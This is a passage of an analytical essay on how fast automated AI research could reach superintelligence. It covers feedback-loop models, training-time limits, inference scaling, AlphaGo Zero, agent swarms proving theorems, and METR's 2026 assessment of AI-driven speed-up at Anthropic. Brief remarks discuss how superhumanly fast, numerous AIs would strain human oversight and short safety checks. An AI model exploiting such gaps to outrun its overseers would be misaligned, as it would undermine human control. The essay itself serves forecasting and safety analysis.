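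AI could also improve some parts of the training process and not others. Progress would then look like the start of an explosion but stall, because the unimproved parts would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop might first produce AI that is much better at improving algorithms but only slightly better at everything else. That would count as a fast software explosion but still leave a long way to go to superintelligence.

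### The time it takes to train a model

Buying more chips can't remove every delay. Training is a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the one before. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that more chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening any one of them takes better technology, such as faster chips.

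Training time sets a minimum length for the interval. If each new generation of AI needs a two-month training run and superintelligence is five generations away, the interval lasts at least ten months, however brilliant the researchers are. Designing the next model during the current run doesn't remove this minimum if each generation has to be smart enough to design the one after it.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of the gains in efficiency to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can make the run three times shorter and still give the model ten times as much effective training. Repeating this would cut run times from 60 days to 20 and then to less than 7, and the total would never exceed 90 days. But each step needs another thirtyfold gain, so shorter runs can keep up with an acceleration in research but can't cause it. At the old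 pace of a threefold gain per year, a thirtyfold gain took about three years. Finding the first one in 60 days means working at about 19 times that pace, and finding the third in a week means about 170 times.

It's possible to work out how long a run should last. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date, its stock of chips is fixed, and each run uses the software available on the day it starts. An early start gives the model more training, while a late start gives it better software. If efficiency grows at a rate g, then a run of length D provides effective training in proportion to

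D × e^(−gD)

which is greatest when D = 1/g. With efficiency tripling every year, the best length is about 11 months. (Real runs are shorter, partly because companies expect to have better chips soon.) If software progress becomes ten times faster, it falls to about 33 days. Companies would have good reason to cut training times as progress sped up, so training looks more likely to delay the loop than to stop it. At that pace, a six-week safety check would take longer than training the model.

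Better prompting, extra tools and short rounds of further training can all improve an existing model without replacing it. Forethought cites an analysis in which single techniques of this kind often helped as much in a particular field as five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundred times. Such techniques could keep progress going between major training runs. However, further training has been getting longer as companies rely on it to develop new abilities, and nobody knows how much a model can improve before it needs replacing.

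Trammell worries more generally that research takes time however many people do it, whereas in standard models enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. If a robot factory hired every engineer in the world, its productivity still wouldn't double in ten minutes, because someone has to find the improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell treats the ability to divide up research and combine the results as a technology in its own right.

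If that technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly than AI technology as a whole, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same records. That would give a large one-time improvement at the start. But their shared blind spots would remain a handicap. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has measured how quickly coordination among AI researchers can improve, so it isn't clear which outcome to expect.

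### If the software loop stalls

Most of the arguments so far hold the number of chips fixed, which makes the software loop easier to study, but no one expects that number to stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year. That growth matters most when r is below 1, because new chips keep adding AI researchers to a loop that would otherwise slow down.

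The effect is large. In the earlier example, where the first doubling of software quality takes two months, ten doublings at r = 0.5 take about 170 years with fixed chips, but only about four and a half if the chips available for research grow 3.3-fold a year. With r = 0.8, the time falls from four years to about a year and a half. In the long run, software improves at

r/(1 − r)

times the growth rate of the chips, so at r = 0.5 the two grow equally fast. This calculation counts chips only as a source of research labour. It also assumes that they keep multiplying at the recent rate, which needs a great deal of money, electricity and factory space.

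Chip supply could itself speed up, for example if AI designs better chips. According to Forethought, r has been about 7 for computer hardware historically and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. Those are much stronger returns than any estimate for AI software. But each round of improvement takes much longer than a software update because the new chips have to be manufactured.

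Better AI models also earn more revenue and attract more investment, which companies can spend on chips and data centres to train still better models. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine loops like this across the economy. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, but the simulation suggests that modest automation elsewhere could make up for a weak software loop.

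These slower loops need more people's consent. A company can improve its software in private, but a data centre needs land, power and permits. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the software loop stalls but chip supply keeps growing quickly, the interval between the first AI that runs its own research and superintelligence will probably be several years. If chip growth also slows, an interval of decades becomes much more plausible.

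### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Better statistics about the past can't fix most of these problems, so researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere have called for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents as cheaper labour, or just asking research managers how much more they could do with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

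The survey of managers is the least likely to help, because no manager could detect the effect of a ceiling when labour only doubles. In the CES table, doubling the labour makes progress 1.41 times faster if the speed-up has no ceiling and 1.38 times faster if the ceiling is below 6. With a hundred times the labour, the figures are 10 and 3.9. An experiment could distinguish those, but only AI labour is cheap enough to multiply that far.

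Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT's training, and the same amount of time to work on it. Researchers could see how large a group can get before agents start repeating one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The experiment would have to separate wasted effort from the ordinary difficulty of finding new ideas once the easy ones are gone.

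Experiments on a small model like NanoGPT can't show whether research needs experiments near frontier scale. To find out, someone has to take a set of improvements that worked on small models and test them on very large ones. Only AI companies have enough chips to do this, and they presumably already run similar tests when they decide what goes into their next model. They could publish how often promising improvements still work at full scale.

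The companies could also publish how quickly their models have become cheaper to train and run since 2024. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating in 85% of the cases where efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth. Knowing this rate alone would remove about 45% of the uncertainty over whether the loop accelerates, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24%. The companies already have the figures in their training records, so they wouldn't need to run an experiment.

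## Whether longer runs and more copies can carry a near-human system to superintelligence

A company with its first automated AI researcher can get more out of it without better software by running it faster, giving it longer to think about each problem, or putting thousands of copies to work at once. If that were enough to reach superintelligence, the interval could be extremely short, because nobody would need to discover or train anything new.

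In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms of superhuman mind. Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that work together so well that they far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Running a system faster or in more copies leads towards the speed and collective forms. The AI Futures Project's test for superintelligence is about quality, since it compares the AI's skill with the best human's. Bostrom thought each form could eventually develop the other two, so the interval depends on how long fast, numerous, near-human systems would need to produce something smarter than themselves.

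### Thirty thousand copies at thirty times human speed

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, each researcher at a company gives way to 30 AIs that think 30 times faster. If the company had 1,000 researchers, it now has 30,000 AIs, and on paper they do

30,000 × 30 = 900,000

researcher-years of work every year. If the penalty for parallel work makes output grow only with the square root of the number of copies, the total is

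√30,000 × 30 ≈ 5,200

The drop is smaller than it looks, because the same rule applies to people. It would make the 1,000 human researchers worth only about 32, so the AIs would still do about 164 times as much as the staff they replaced, compared with 900 times without the penalty. The square root is only a convenient illustration. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is a slightly weaker penalty, in which output grows with the number of copies to the power 0.6. Under that assumption, the AIs would be worth about 14,600 researchers.

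Speed avoids this penalty, because a fast researcher can finish one piece of work before starting the next. In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times faster, while researchers who think 30 times faster make it 5.5 times faster. Both figures are low partly because experiments need chips as well as ideas. Matching the thirtyfold increase in speed with more copies alone would take about 290 times as many researchers.

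Neither change makes any single AI more capable. One of these AIs could do forty years of research in sixteen months, so it would outpace human rivals at anything that just needs more hours of competent work. That speed wouldn't help with a problem that no researcher of the same ability could solve in forty years.

### What a millionfold software gain would buy

Better software can also make each AI smarter. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate Davidson and Houlden borrowed, measures software progress in effective compute, meaning how much more computing power would have brought the same improvement without better software. He suggests that each tenfold gain could give a company 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times faster and about 1.2 standard deviations better within a given profession.

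Greenblatt's median guess is that software improves about a millionfold in the first year after full automation, if the company goes as fast as possible. That is six tenfold gains, which would change the company's AI workforce as follows.

| | At full automation | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent human workers, on paper | 1 million | 4 billion |
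| Ability in AI research | about that of the 10th-best human | roughly 6 standard deviations above the best human |

Faster thinking accounts for only a factor of 5 in the starting speed. The rest comes from working round the clock, coordinating better and handing easier work to a cheaper model.

The ability figure is the least certain. It rests partly on exam results for two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, and its scores were higher by 0.5 standard deviations (on the SAT, an American college entrance exam) to 1.9 (on a calculus exam). Comparing human brain sizes with IQ scores would suggest a much larger gain, of 3 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. Greenblatt gives that comparison less weight, and warns that extra ability, though very useful within the human range, might bring little benefit just beyond it.

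Whether this workforce would count as superintelligent depends on the comparison group. Greenblatt puts a company's best few researchers about 3 standard deviations above its median employee. The AI Futures Project's test requires twice that gap, so an AI 6 standard deviations above the median would just qualify as a superintelligent AI researcher. But in a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so an AI would need to be 10 above it. On these figures, a millionfold gain is about enough for the research milestone but well short of what general superintelligence would require.

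Without the gain in ability, the company would nominally have 4 billion workers, none of them better than the 10th-best human researcher. That would still transform the economy and make oversight much harder. An AI running at 200 times human speed loses the equivalent of 200 days of human thinking for each day it waits for a human reviewer. Greenblatt thinks AIs 4 standard deviations above the human range might just barely be controllable with extensive human auditing, but only if developers sharply limited their speed and numbers and made them wait for people to respond.

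### How longer runs help, and where they stop helping

A model can use extra time to attempt a problem repeatedly, explore different lines of reasoning and abandon those that fail, or go back over its work and fix mistakes. Researchers call this inference scaling, because inference means running a model after training.

Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

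1 − 0.99^n

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 63% in a hundred attempts and more than 99% in five hundred. But if it has no chance of success on a single attempt, more attempts don't help.

The model must also recognise a right answer when it finds one. Suppose it makes 10,000 attempts, 100 of them correct, and its check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. That share would be the same after a million attempts. A second, equally accurate check whose errors were independent of the first's would raise it to 80%, but a model that rereads its own work may well miss the same mistakes again. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof and accept essentially no invalid proofs,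 so extra attempts there are far more useful.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about which tasks benefit. Longer runs help most, he argues, when a solution is easy to verify and when people would need methodical reasoning and a long time to find it. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times as much computing power for each answer often helps as much as using three to ten times as much in training. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase per answer is worth about a fivefold increase in training.

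By that rule, matching Greenblatt's millionfold gain through longer runs alone would take nearly 400 million times as much computing power for each answer. No company has that much to spare. If a company used the chips that run all 30,000 copies to answer one question, the gain would be equivalent to about 1,400 times as much training. That could be a big improvement, but only on one question at a time. Longer runs and more copies use the same chips, so if every answer takes a hundred times as much computing power, the company can run only 300 copies instead of 30,000.

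The rule also assumes that performance keeps rising. Ord writes that many techniques reach a plateau that extra computing power can't get past, and that raising it takes substantial research. But developers have raised it quickly. OpenAI's o3 model made use of 10,000 times as much computing power on one test as the company's smallest reasoning model.

If long runs make the first human-level systems more expensive than human workers, safety researchers could have some time to study them before they spread through the economy. But some regulations, including the European Union's AI Act, single out models by how much computing power went into training them, which could understate what a model can do in long runs. Ord calculates that a model given 10,000 times as much computing power for each answer could perform like one with about a thousand times as much training. A safety check that uses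 only short runs could also miss abilities that appear when a developer runs the same model for days.

### Training the next model on the results

If a model needs a long run to find a good answer, its developer can train the next model to give that answer quickly. The next model then starts from a higher level, and a long run takes it higher still. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play at Go this way in 2017.

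AlphaGo Zero used a network to estimate, from a board position, which moves a skilled player might choose and who would win. The program played 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it ran the network thousands of times to explore how the game might continue, and this search produced better moves than the network did alone. Training then improved the network's predictions of the search results and the winners of the games. The improved network guided the next round of search, and the process repeated.

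After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That version had taken months to train. Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could beat it 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero stopped improving. Its final Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players.

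The network absorbed only part of the benefit of the search. Without search, the final version had an Elo rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The Elo formula implies that it would win only about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. AlphaGo Zero's long runs thus gave it lasting, professional-level skill, but it still needed to search before every move to play far beyond the human level.

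Ord suggests that developers could do something similar with language models by letting a model reason at length and then training its successor to reach the same answers without the reasoning. Each round might take much less time than the gap between major training runs, which would remove one of the main delays in the software feedback loop. He doesn't know whether it would work. Progress might soon level off, each new model might have to be much bigger, or the engineering might take years. In July 2026, Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that AI improving AI probably wouldn't start an intelligence explosion, but he stressed the "probably".

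Go is an unusually favourable case because the program can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. For essays, Ord suggests having a model write many, edit them over several rounds and keep only the most original and error-free as training data. But the quality of that data depends on the model's own judgement. If 5% of bad essays pass its check, the next model learns from those too, and it may become more confident in the same mistakes.

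If the method works outside games, it would leave little time for safety checks between models. AlphaGo Zero's entire improvement took 40 days, which is less than the length of one six-week safety check. Outsiders might not know the improvement was happening because, as Ord notes, the EU's computing threshold requires oversight only once a developer deploys a model.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

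The most impressive result from many long-running AIs came in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The AIs proved that it can, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

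About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, and they had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, their total would be 880,000 hours, about what one person would work in 440 years of full-time employment. An OpenAI researcher cited in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* said the computing cost several million dollars.

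This result shows that a group of AIs can do something in days that human experts had failed to do for decades, but not how much of the success came from the number of agents and how long they ran. The agents used a new internal model that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version partway through. OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group or an older model on the same problem.

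People also steered the work. OpenAI's staff had different groups of agents try to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 100 agents took 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff later used another AI tool to collect the groups' best ideas and share them. An automated AI researcher would have to make such decisions itself.

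The agents had human mathematics to build on too. Quanta Magazine reports that they relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The outside force in their construction wasn't smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. Getting around that obstacle was an extraordinary achievement by the agents, but people had already come up with the unusual approach that made it possible.

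Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a project that needed fewer agents and far more organisation. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. They produced 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

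The agents' first attempts failed. They soon lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. Work from those attempts makes up only about 7% of the substantial lines in the final proof. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a shared platform that kept a map of which theorems depended on which others. Each agent could use it to choose a theorem to prove, search for existing results and add its own. Their collective ability therefore depended on how they divided and recorded the work, as well as on how many there were.

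But they were following a proof that people had already written. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has a grant to do the same job by hand, called the achievement extraordinary. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, only about what computer checking can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

### Abilities that extra thinking may not supply

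In an August 2026 talk, the mathematician Terence Tao divided problem solving into several stages and said AI was pretty good at providing and verifying proofs (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). Someone also has to find a problem worth solving, which Ord argues may be half the work or more in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published two weeks before the Navier–Stokes result.

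Ord's reason is that there are far too many possible questions. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could settle each one in a microsecond would still not reach the important ones before the stars burnt out. More labour hardly helps with this search. If a statement is a string of symbols from a set of fifty, 900,000 times as much labour extends an exhaustive search only to statements three or four symbols longer. A good mathematician avoids almost all of this search by knowing where to look.

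Starting a new field is harder still. Ord points out that someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. An AI thinking at thirty times human speed would still need 67 years to do two thousand years of thinking. The comparison is rough, since few people in those centuries worked on geometry, but it shows how long equally able minds can miss an idea within their reach.

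Ord doesn't rule out that AI could learn to do these things, but he explains why the skill might be hard to train. Nobody has a good test for whether a question is worth asking, so developers lack the clear reward that helped AI learn to prove theorems. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't contradict his point, because people chose the question.

Extra thinking also helps much less when the difficulty is seeing something correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for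 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less on perception than on text and symbols, probably because a model can reason at length about a picture without correcting what it misread at the start.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy things. AI researchers can also get most of their data as numbers instead of pictures. More relevantly, the top five models all scored 100% when they needed to succeed only once in several attempts. They could find the right answer but didn't give it reliably. Small errors add up in a long run. If each step is right 97% of the time, a process gets through ten steps without a mistake 74% of the time, and through a hundred steps only 5% of the time. The 11-day Fermat project could run to millions of lines because Lean caught the errors.

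### How far success in mathematics carries over to AI research

Some parts of AI research are a lot like proving theorems. An AI can try thousands of ways to make a program run faster and measure each one, and it can see within hours whether a new training method improves a small model. Many copies and long runs should help a great deal with this work.

Even there, progress can level off early, as it did in METR's NanoGPT test. The agents in the two-paper experiment settled for poor ideas with time and money left, and more time didn't help because they didn't know how to use it. Those systems were weaker than the one that solved Navier–Stokes. An automated AI researcher would use the time better, but only because it has more skill, and that skill has to come from something other than longer runs.

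Patel argues that AI companies don't need new theories. That is a reasonable reply to Ord when it comes to steady improvement, but it is less convincing if reaching superintelligence requires an idea as unusual as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's, which most specialists in their field weren't pursuing.

An AI might be able to develop research taste in the way AlphaGo Zero developed its intuition from finished games, by predicting how an experiment will turn out, running it and learning from the result. If each experiment took one chip an hour, a company with 100,000 chips could run as many experiments as AlphaGo Zero played games, 29 million, in about 12 days. The AI might become very good at judging small experiments. To become good at judging large ones, it would need its lessons from small experiments to hold at a much bigger scale, or it would need to learn directly from many frontier-sized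 training runs, and no company can afford more than a few of those.

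## How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

Nobody has yet observed an automated AI researcher, but by late 2026 outsiders had begun to measure how much AI was helping human researchers. If that help already made progress much faster, that would be some evidence about how fast AI research might go without people.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to list its shares on the stock market. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute,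 staff numbers and AI use. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and it neither requested nor received access to unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and it wrote that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising.

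The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, so one year brought about as much progress as two years had earlier. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies across the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

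When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In an interview Brinsa describes, one researcher said that some ideas used to go untested because coding them took a day or two, and that people now test many more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.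 AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This could be the most important finding for estimating the interval before superintelligence, because the dispute over the software feedback loop is largely about bottlenecks. It is also among the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the details.

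Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included the bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

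METR also disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. The public case for "about twice" is therefore a benchmark result with a wide range, plus the judgement of a fairly independent group that has seen unpublished evidence. That is much better than a company's word alone, but outsiders cannot check whether that evidence supports the figure.

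### What the companies reported about themselves

Anthropic's estimates rose during the year. In April 2026 it wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. In August it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

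The number 2 matters because one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, is a doubling of the overall pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July.

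Anthropic has also published a graph showing the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation over time. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If the trend is a fair guide, people were still leading the research in autumn 2026. But the graph counts easy and hard tasks equally, and the last few tasks may take much longer to automate than the trend implies.

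OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

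Kwa's formula from an earlier METR note, which assumes AI does its share of the work instantly, turns the 46% into a rough estimate of the speedup. If all research consisted of tasks like these, and failures wasted no time, the staff would work 1/(1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9 times as fast as without AI, up from 1.3 times in March. The true gain could easily be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to deal with the failures.

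In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This clearly doesn't mean it can do them reliably, given the results on much shorter tasks a month later. The Rundown AI adds that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts.

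OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They also had more computing power, so the increase wasn't all due to the agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures do.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

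Kwa (2026) tried to work out the real gain. The quantity in question is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, to get as much done without AI. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In the Cobb-Douglas case, eight times the code then gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times the research output.

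Kwa found that the overall gain does not depend heavily on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, because researchers can move their time around. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will cut back on coding, perhaps to 17% of their time. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must write it about 23 times faster, and the hours they save bring the overall gain to 2.75. If extra code is a very good substitute for other work, they will spend 95% of their time on coding. They then need to write code only 4.2 times faster, and the gain is 3.1.

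A bigger problem is that the new code may be worth less than the old. AI probably helps most with unimportant code, and allowing for this lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same work. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase in lines amounts to a 4.4-fold increase in work done, and the gain in research is about 2.

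People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Some may code more because it has become fun, and not notice that it isn't helping. The developers in the early-2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about 20%. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

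Even researchers who work 2.5 times faster don't make AI progress 2.5 times faster, because they still need chips to test their ideas. A rough formula from Greenblatt makes software progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. If the supply of research chips keeps to its old path, software progress speeds up by a factor of

2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7

Software is also only part of AI progress. If it used to account for half, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and bigger training runs still add as much as they did before, overall progress is only about 1.3 times as fast as it was.

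Cotra does a similar calculation in the opposite direction, starting from METR's estimate. If AI has doubled the overall pace through software alone, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, the gain in labour must be roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. After several months it must be higher still, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while hiring continues at the old rate. Cotra's final estimate is a gain in labour of perhaps 10 times.

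| How many times faster than before | From Anthropic's code, second quarter of 2026 | From METR's estimate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2.5 | about 10 |
| Software progress | 1.7 | 2 to 3 |
| Overall progress | 1.3 | 2 |

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, compared with a median of 4 times in a March survey. AI's help may really have grown this much in a few months, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the fourfold gain is very unlikely, if it means that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. People also tend to report bigger gains in speed than in the value of their work. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, the median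 reported gain was threefold for speed but only 1.4-fold to twofold for value.

Extra chips could explain part of the difference. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not for research. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from 80% to 44%.

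This would also bring the two columns of the table closer together. In Cotra's version, making software progress three times faster takes nine times the labour if the supply of research chips doesn't change. With three times as many research chips as usual, it takes only three times the labour, not counting the extra labour needed because ideas have become harder to find.

Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic can get extra chips without driving up their cost. If the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, AI's share would return to 80%. METR may also have deliberately credited AI with the effect of the extra chips, since the chips would have been much less useful without AI. That is reasonable for explaining the past year but less helpful for predicting the interval, because a software feedback loop is supposed to run on chips the company already owns. A company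 can move chips from training or customers to experiments, but it has a limited number to move.

### Forecasters bring the date forward

METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted "about twice as fast, perhaps 80% due to AI" into a pace multiplier of 1.7 from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, dividing the gain on a logarithmic scale). This was five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario and far above what the AI Futures Model had predicted less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the predicted chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026 was less than 4%.

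In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029 at 50%. In November, after trying several methods, all the forecasters expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development a lot. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028.

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
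| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

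The agreement between these methods adds only limited support, because they share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's data about itself or on METR's reading of that data, so an error there would move several dates at once. Some of the simple extrapolations also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates will be too late if AI's help keeps growing.
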